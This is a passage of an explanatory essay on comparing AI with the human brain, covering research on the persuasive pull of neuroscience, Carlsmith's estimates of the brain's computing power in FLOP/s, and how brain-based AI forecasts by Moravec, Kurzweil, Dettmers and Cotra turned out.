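Some people find the hundredfold gap reassuring because they think a model with only 1 per cent of the brain's connections must be a long way from rivalling people. This argument assumes that a machine needs roughly as many connections as the brain to do so. The alarm over GPT-4 relied on a different assumption, that having that many connections is enough. Counting the brain's synapses provides no evidence for either. Anyone who accepts the first assumption because its conclusion is welcome has little basis for objecting when others accept the second.

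The same gap can also be used to argue for bigger models. In *The secret of lightness* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan suggests that a capable "programmatic reasoner" ought to be possible with something like 30 billion parameters. He then raises an objection he calls fair. The brain has hundreds of trillions of "parameters", in the form of synapses, and the largest models have not come close, so does he want to design a beetle's brain or a superintelligence? The objection has some force as a guess that more parameters might help, but as a claim that they are required, it fails for the same reason as the reassuring version of the comparison.

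### Do comparisons with the brain persuade people?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a claim about brain size changes what people think of AI. The viral charts show that such numbers attract attention, but 5 million views don't show how many people believed the comparison. The nearest evidence comes from a long series of experiments on whether people are too easily impressed by neuroscience, and from recent work on the language used to describe AI.

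In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others were circular, only restating the finding. Half also included neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, and the circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The added neuroscience was that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobes.

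The team tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad ones. It didn't raise the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

Other researchers have repeated the result several times. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran five new experiments with 797 people in all, using bad explanations. In the new and original data combined, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations with neuroscience tend to be longer, and people like long explanations, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, varied length separately, with 381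 participants (their abstract counts 322). Length and neuroscience each affected ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. The difference between good and bad explanations was about three times as large.

Their other two experiments come closer to the way people talk about brain-scale machines. In one, 255 people chose between a good explanation and a bad one, and they usually chose well, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. In the other, with 159 people, a plain reference to the brain worked about as well as technical jargon. If the same is true of AI, a company could benefit from mentioning synapses without describing them in any detail. That is far from certain, because the brain is at least relevant to psychology, while its relevance to a computer's memory is in dispute.

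The effect doesn't appear every time. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a study run in lectures between 2008 and 2022, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's. In the team's later online study, which had 430 participants and covered a range of topics, neuroscience did raise ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

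Väth and colleagues also cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants in total, which found a mild but clear effect overall. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was. So people may enjoy an explanation that mentions the brain without believing its conclusion much more firmly.

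Brain images have persuaded readers less than words have. In a well-known 2008 experiment, David McCabe and Alan Castel found that readers agreed more with a news article about brain scans as lie detectors if it came with a brain image, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. In all the data combined, the effect shrank to 0.07, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.14. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with a total of 385 students, one of which tested words and pictures together. The irrelevant text raised ratings, and brain scans did not raise them further. Farah and Hook (2013) had already reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* and found little support for the idea that brain images have undue influence.

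In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. About one person in ten compared AI to a brain. Of the 20 common metaphors the team identified, "brain", "god" and "thief" best predicted how much people trusted AI and wanted to use it, with "thief" predicting less trust. These are correlations, so they don't establish that hearing AI called a brain makes people trust it. People who already trust AI may be more inclined to call it a brain.

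Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran an experiment with 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited so that one group read human-like descriptions and another read the same content in plainer terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, who is responsible when it causes harm, how well safety tests work, and whether it is good for society.

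The wording made little or no difference to participants' answers. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially, so one sitting was long enough to change people's minds. Hou and colleagues caution that human-like language could still have an effect if people encounter it repeatedly over months or years.

"Brain-scale" is a choice of words, like those that Hou and colleagues varied to little effect. "GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters" is a claim about what is coming, like those in the articles about catastrophe, and it might have impressed people just as much without the brain comparison. An experiment could separate the effect of the number from the effect of the comparison by giving all participants the same parameter count and telling only half of them how many synapses a person has.

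## How many computer operations would match the brain's spikes?

Counting parameters and synapses compares how much a model and a brain can store, but not how much computation each does per second. For that, people often ask how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would match a brain. Carlsmith tried to answer this in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The published estimates he collected range from about 10¹² operations per second to 10⁴³ for a simulation that tracks single molecules.

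### A spike is not a FLOP

A spike is a pulse of voltage and a FLOP is a step of arithmetic, so no measurement of a spike could reveal how many FLOPs it contains.

An estimate is still possible if the question changes slightly. Weather forecasters use FLOPs to calculate how air will move, although the air itself performs no calculations. Similarly, one can ask how many FLOPs a computer would need to work out the effects of each spike accurately enough for the simulated brain to do what a real one does. The answer doesn't depend on any likeness between brains and computers, but it does depend heavily on what counts as "accurately enough".

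Carlsmith judges a match by performance on tasks, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and leaves out consciousness. He argues that a process inside a cell can affect performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore leave out the rest of the cells' chemistry. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and gives it more weight than the other three methods.

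### Multiplying synapses by spikes

The central calculation has three inputs:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike through synapse = FLOP/s

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so its synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike a synapse receives, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The low figure of one FLOP is the single addition needed in the simplest model of a synapse, where an arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage. An artificial unit also has to multiply because its inputs can be any number, whereas a spike either arrives or doesn't. Since a synapse's strength seems to hold only a few bits, Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

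The high figure of 100 FLOPs per spike allows for some of what that model omits. The current at a real synapse rises and fades over several milliseconds, which can affect when the receiving cell fires. One published estimate uses 40 FLOPs per spike for this, so 100 leaves some room for other complications.

The table starts from 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, and changes one thing at a time.

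| Change | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 10¹³ |
| 10 spikes per second | 10¹⁵ |
| 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse | 10¹⁶ |
| Update every synapse every millisecond, spike or no spike | 10¹⁷ |
| Replace every neuron with a deep network | 2 × 10²¹ |

Many older estimates use the same formula with firing rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second, and differ mostly in the rates and synapse counts they assume. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because a flaw in the formula would affect all of them.

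The number of operations depends heavily on how often each synapse is updated, a choice that is easy to miss. Carlsmith's calculation counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but some brain simulations recalculate every synapse a thousand times a second. If a synapse receives one spike per second, 999 of those updates involve no new spike. The extra updates may still be necessary if the state of a quiet synapse matters in some way that the simple model misses.

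### Deciding when to fire

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron many times between spikes. For 10¹¹ neurons, a simple function like those in artificial networks, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the currents through a cell's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this last model is probably more detailed than necessary and uses it for the top of his range.

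Carlsmith expects learning to fit in the same range. Training an artificial network by the usual method takes only a few times as much computation per example as running it, and many of the changes in a learning brain happen slowly. He also expects the brain's other signalling to add little. One study estimates that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, each use only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, so it would be strange if they did most of the computing. He is less sure about electrical synapses, through which current passes directly between cells. If a program had to update them every millisecond, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to keep the added computation small.

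Carlsmith's estimates for synapses, firing and learning are all roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He says that he didn't analyse the three independently, so the matching ranges don't confirm one another. He started with one FLOP per spike, added a margin of 10 to 100 times, and noticed how much that would cover.

### From 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, or below 10¹³

Carlsmith's largest doubt about firing concerns dendrites, which do more than add up their inputs. Modeling them may not take much more computation. A simple neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a 10-FLOP function would need 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each added up 100 inputs and applied their own 10-FLOP function, before the cell body combined the ten results and applied a final one, the neuron could do more interesting things but would need only 1,120 FLOPs. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of such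 functions can't exceed the number of inputs. Dendrites would add more computation if the program had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not spikes arrived.

A much higher estimate comes from the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron. It performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. Spieler and colleagues later found one. At two FLOPs per parameter each millisecond, their 53,000-parameter network would put the whole brain at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and their 8,000-parameter variant at about 2 × 10¹⁸. Both are still above Carlsmith's main range, but the drop shows that the original figure is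 weak evidence of what a brain requires.

The true requirement could also be far below 10¹³. Neurons are noisy, and groups of them often seem to carry the same information. One study Carlsmith cites suggests that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of cells. A program might then need to track only those variables.

Carlsmith also tried the mechanistic method on a machine whose speed he knew. The V100, a graphics chip made by Nvidia, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting spikes through synapses could overstate the brain's computing power in the same way, or understate it if some of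 the important work happens inside the parts being counted.

Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more convincing than those for a higher one. Others have leaned higher, including participants in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, who favoured a level of detail that would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. However, people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample, and emulating a brain is more demanding than matching its performance.

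### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computation the computer uses, and scales up to the whole brain, without counting spikes. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres connect it to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre signals an edge or a movement ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 calculations to detect one. That makes 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina.

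The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses, so Moravec's figure becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But Moravec did not count how the retina anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Deep networks that predict the retina's spikes suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, and so 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. These networks may use far more arithmetic than the task needs. Carlsmith also had to guess how much more computation they would need to cover a whole retina.

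Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their pace. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation, and that this kind of recognition occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so scaling from that 1 per cent to the whole brain meant multiplying by another 1,000 to 10,000, which gave 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

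These figures overlap with the spike calculation, but Carlsmith admits that two of the inputs are little more than guesses. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so it may not make sense to assign a fixed share of it to naming pictures. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a more confident conclusion by the engineer Eric Drexler, which faces the same difficulty. Drexler compared AI programs for tasks such as speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". His speech example assumes that a program running at 10⁹ FLOP/s does the work of at least a thousandth of the brain. If the right share were a millionth, the estimate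 for the whole brain would be a thousand times higher.

### What the brain's energy allows

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures the number of possible states, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost, and the machine pays for this by giving off heat. The minimum for each bit is

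E = k × T × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvins, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary 8-bit multiplication or addition starts with two 8-bit numbers and ends with one, so it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's power at the brain's temperature could do about 10²¹ of these operations per second. The multiplier circuits that engineers build also erase hundreds of bits of intermediate results, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ operations per second.

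This would settle the matter only if the brain worked by ordinary FLOPs, because a computation doesn't have to erase anything. A machine that adds 58 and 23 loses the original numbers if it stores only 81, but it can recover the 58 if it also keeps the 23. In principle, a brain could erase few bits while doing computation that would take many FLOPs to copy. Carlsmith compares this to knowing how much mortar went into an old bridge. If every brick needs a pound of mortar, the mortar limits the number of bricks, but only if the bridge is made of brick.

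He finds it more persuasive that brain tissue operates far above Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit. One spike in the cortex releases tens of billions of times that much energy. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 36 times the minimum, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ such molecules per second. If each useful step in the brain takes at least one molecule, and one FLOP can replace each step, roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough. Several experts, though not all, were confident about arguments of this kind. These arguments make a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s hard to believe but don't rule it out.

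### Moving information around

Computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, and brains devote much of their volume and energy to axons. The communication method therefore estimates how much information the brain moves and infers how much computing would accompany it. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that each spike carries about 10 bits. On that basis, he estimated that neurons send about 10¹¹ bytes per second to their neighbours and 10⁹ over longer distances. The V100 chip moves about 10¹² bytes per second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If evolution designed computation about as well as it designed communication, the brain's computing might also be no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

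Comparing memory suggests the opposite, however. Storing the brain's synapses at one byte each would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. By the same reasoning, the brain's computing would match that of thousands of chips. Carlsmith did not check Christiano's numbers and gives them little weight.

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used an existing test of supercomputers. The test measures how many edges, or lines between points, a machine can follow per second while searching a large network, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Nobody can run the test on a brain, so Grace treated neurons as points, synapses as edges, and each spike through a synapse as following an edge. If the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, its rate is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, with 0.23 ×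 10¹⁴ TEPS.

By these figures, the brain was anywhere from slightly slower than Sequoia to 28 times faster. ScienceAlert's *Your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers* reported only the top of the range. It also reassured readers that people should be able to out-think robots for some time yet. Even the top figure doesn't support that, because following edges quickly isn't the same as thinking well. The longer account of the estimate, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), makes the comparison conditional on "several assumptions", which the headline omitted.

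AI Impacts also converted the brain's TEPS score into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains have the same ratio, they would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This isn't a separate check on Carlsmith's main estimate, because the brain's TEPS score is just the number of spikes through synapses, which Carlsmith's estimate also uses. The result is higher because it allows over 500 FLOPs per spike instead of 1 to 100, and the only basis for the higher rate is the design of those eight supercomputers.

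### Enough, with the right software

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic, main range | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Mechanistic, a deep network for every neuron | About 10²¹ |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional, deep networks of the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | At most about 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | At most 10¹⁴ |
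| Communication, from TEPS | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to match the brain's performance, given suitable software, which could be extremely difficult to write. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10 per cent. These estimates are his personal judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His estimates also allow for a requirement anywhere between the two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

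People who quote the result as "the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s" present an amount that would probably be enough, like the bricks in Carlsmith's bridge analogy, as a measurement of the brain. The figure is also not a minimum.

Science ABC's *The Human Brain Vs. Supercomputers… Which One Wins?* says the brain has "more raw computing power" than any supercomputer ever built, a claim that requires an equivalence between brain activity and computer operations. The same article gives the speed of El Capitan, the fastest machine on the November 2025 ranking, as 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 18 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Someone could defend the claim with a higher estimate, such as one that assigns a deep network to every neuron, but would have to explain why that estimate is right. Someone else could just as easily use the bottom of the range to claim that El Capitan equals 180,000 brains.

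### Is one chip one brain?

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost about $10,000 and reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, already within his main range. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, runs at well over 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Its speed depends on the numerical precision used, so a speed quoted without the precision is incomplete.

| Precision | B200 peak speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
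| 64-bit | About 4 × 10¹³ |

Nvidia also advertises 8-bit and 16-bit figures twice as high, which assume that half of a network's weights are zero and the chip can skip them. The 64-bit figure is the right one to compare with El Capitan's, since the supercomputer ranking uses that precision. For the spike calculation, the 8-bit figure is the fairest choice, because Carlsmith thought 8 bits would be enough. At 8 bits, one B200 matches 450 brains at the bottom of his main range and 1/22 of a brain at the top. If each neuron needed the original deep network, matching one brain would take more than 400,000 B200s.

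Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the right figure, a B200 doesn't have enough memory to store one weight per synapse. It has about 180 gigabytes, so even 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would fill more than 500 B200s. Izhikevich ran into this problem when he simulated a network on the scale of a human brain. Storing the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the network's wiring at every step.

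The chip would also spend most of its time waiting for data from memory, which it can read at about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. In the simplest spike model, each spike through a synapse requires fetching one weight and doing one addition. At one byte per weight, the chip could handle at most 8 × 10¹² of these spikes per second, just short of the lowest estimate for a brain, while using less than a 500th of its arithmetic speed. It would do worse in practice because the weights it needs are scattered across memory. Language models partly avoid this bottleneck by using each weight for many tokens or users at once. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication, and warns that his FLOP/s figures therefore can't show which actual computers could match a person.

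A program that did the brain's tasks differently might need much less memory, but someone would have to create it. With today's methods that means training, which takes far more computation than running the finished program. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about 4.9 million games against itself. Hardware that took an hour per game would have needed about 560 years just to play those games. Similarly, a chip fast enough to run a program as capable as a person could be far too slow to train one. A faster chip also wouldn't provide the training data or a method that works.

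## How have forecasts based on the brain's computing power turned out?

An estimate of the brain's computing power becomes a forecast once someone attaches a date to it. The argument usually has four steps:

1. Doing the brain's work on a computer would take some number of operations per second.
2. If past trends continue, computers of a given price will reach that speed in a certain year.
3. Once researchers have such computers, they will soon work out the software.
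4. So human-level machine intelligence will arrive around that year.

Errors in the first step have a limited effect on the forecast because computers have improved exponentially. If their speed doubles every 18 months, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the forecast only five years too early. An error in the third step could be any size, because trends in computer speed don't show how long the software will take.

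### Right about the chips

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) credits him with nearly getting the hardware right and gives 2008 as the actual year. But 2008 was when a supercomputer first reached 10¹⁵ operations per second. Japan's Earth Simulator had passed 10¹³ in 2002, eight years before Moravec's date. In 2010 there was still nothing close to human-level AI.

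Ten years after the book, Moravec predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. By then he had raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This forecast held up well. Grace (2015) found that hardware prices were within about a factor of three of his projected trend. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card launched in 2022 for about $1,600, can perform about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. The match is only approximate, because Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions, which are more flexible than the arithmetic such a card does best.

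Moravec answered the objection that hardware isn't software by arguing that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines, so the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". He thought earlier researchers had tried to copy conscious reasoning and neglected the unconscious skills beneath it, which need far more computing. He expected robots to acquire those skills in stages, much as animals had, and in a 1999 magazine article he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities. In his later work, he therefore left a gap of 10 to 20 years between the hardware and the intelligence, which people omit when they quote only the hardware date.

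Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach this in 2023. The RTX 4090 graphics card cost more than that and was about 30 times too slow. However, his figure of 200 is at least 100 times the average firing rate that the evidence supports. At one calculation per second per connection, his formula gives 10¹⁴, which the card exceeded a year before his deadline. Whether his predicted date was too early or too late depends on the rate used, so it is weak evidence about whether his method works.

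Kurzweil also accepted that software mattered as much as hardware. He expected the software to take longer, because researchers could develop it only once they had fast enough computers, and he hoped to get much of it by scanning brains and working out how they function. He therefore predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. If it arrives that year, he will have been right about the date, but today's leading models learned mostly from text and practice on tasks, and hardly anything in them came from brain scans.

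### A brain out of reach

Tim Dettmers, then a graduate student working on deep learning, used the same kind of estimate in 2015 to argue that human-level AI was far off. He compared each neuron to a small convolutional network, since its dendrites process signals before passing them to the cell body, and estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ operations per second. He also thought supercomputers would improve more slowly than the forecasters assumed, because moving data between chips was becoming the main obstacle. He concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by machines smarter than people, was unlikely this century.

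Two of Dettmers's inputs are far too high. Like Kurzweil, he assumed an average firing rate of about 200 spikes per second. He also assumed that the average neuron in the cerebellum has 25,000 synapses, based on its very large Purkinje cells, although most of its neurons are tiny cells with only a few synapses. If the cerebellum held three quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons and each had 25,000 synapses, it would have about 1,600 trillion synapses, which is 160 times the 10 trillion that Dettmers gave for the whole brain.

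Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that Dettmers had estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain's machinery, but that AI needs only enough to run an algorithm that does the same job. The two amounts can differ enormously, as Carlsmith's transistor count for the V100 chip showed.

Byrnes's objection is right, because Dettmers needed to show that a machine can't match people with fewer operations than the brain supposedly uses. The hardware is also no longer so remote. About 220,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips have a combined peak speed of 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, and in 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was already planning a site with 550,000 chips of that generation. Dettmers was right that chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice, but the gap between peak and actual speed is much smaller than the one he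 described.

His conclusion about the century can't be proved wrong for a long time. In December 2025 he argued again that human-level AI would not happen, this time mainly because chips were running into physical limits and each further improvement cost more. That argument should be assessed separately because it doesn't depend on how many operations a brain performs.

### How Cotra got from a brain to a date

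Moravec and Kurzweil mostly asked how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the much larger amount of computation needed to train one. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" tried to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She began with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and allowed a trained model ten times as much, or 10¹⁶. She then estimated the computation needed to train such a model by comparing the task with six biological processes or quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes them in a guide to her method.

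The simplest anchor is the lifetime anchor. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have performed about 10²⁴ operations by that age. Cotra set her central estimate much higher because she expected artificial training to be less efficient. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

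For three more anchors, Cotra assumed a network about as large as the brain and estimated how much training it would need. Her central figures were roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹³ training examples. If each example takes one second of thinking, at 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOPs. The total rises in proportion to what Cotra called the horizon, which is how long the model has to think before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. For the last anchor, she assumed a very long horizon and a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

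| Anchor | What it stands for | Training FLOPs, with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ by direct count, 10²⁸ as Cotra's median |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10²⁹–10³², median about 10³¹ |
| Medium horizon | The same, up to 12 days per example | 10³²–10³⁵ |
| Long horizon | The same, up to 32 years per example | 10³⁵–10³⁸ |
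| Genome | Parameters equal to the bytes in human DNA | About 3 × 10³³ |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in history | About 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave the three horizon anchors a combined weight of 65 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low. She then projected when somebody could afford that much training, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. She put the chance of this at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022).

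### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thought it was wrong to forecast AI from the brain's computing power at all. He pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people find the computing comparison more convincing only because they know less about how each uses computation.

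Yudkowsky argued that when advanced AI arrives depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Only the first is easy to graph. The amount of hardware needed keeps falling as knowledge accumulates, so an estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high. He doubted that Cotra had allowed nearly enough for better algorithms. He calculated that, at her assumed rate of improvement, someone with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 could barely train a network with more than a few layers.

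Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that the method is about "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. Cotra had described one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford it, someone will probably have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. A new kind of AI would then bring the date forward without making the calculation useless. Karnofsky also thought Moravec deserved more credit, because most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 may well turn out to be closer.

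The reply has some merit, but even a loose upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy method would work, and Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't. He guessed that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at about the performance he expected from GPT-4. He also conceded that if the calculation provides almost no information about the date, it can't prove that Cotra's date is too late, so he presented his belief in earlier dates as a separate opinion.

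### The mistake was in the algorithms

In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040, and many forecasters now expect an even earlier date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) traces the problem to a part of her calculation unrelated to brains. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 3.

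Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of networks that classify images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise the training of something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part, and a blogger called Nostalgebraist had called it a weak point.

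Her projections of spending and chip prices were close. But she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, that is the difference between an increase of about 2,200 times and one of about 1.5 million times. When John Crox put the new rates into Davidson's version of the calculation, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

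That agrees with what many people in the field now expect, but it doesn't confirm the method, because 2030 hasn't come and Crox already knew how the previous five years had gone. The odder anchors mattered little. According to Alexander, the high and low ones roughly cancel out, and using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Cotra used the brain to set a plausible target, and the date then depended mostly on how quickly the industry moved towards it.

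Cotra's forecast was too late. She had given less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median. Some critics had treated the uncertainty in her calculation as a reason to ignore it, as if an unreliable forecast could only be too early.

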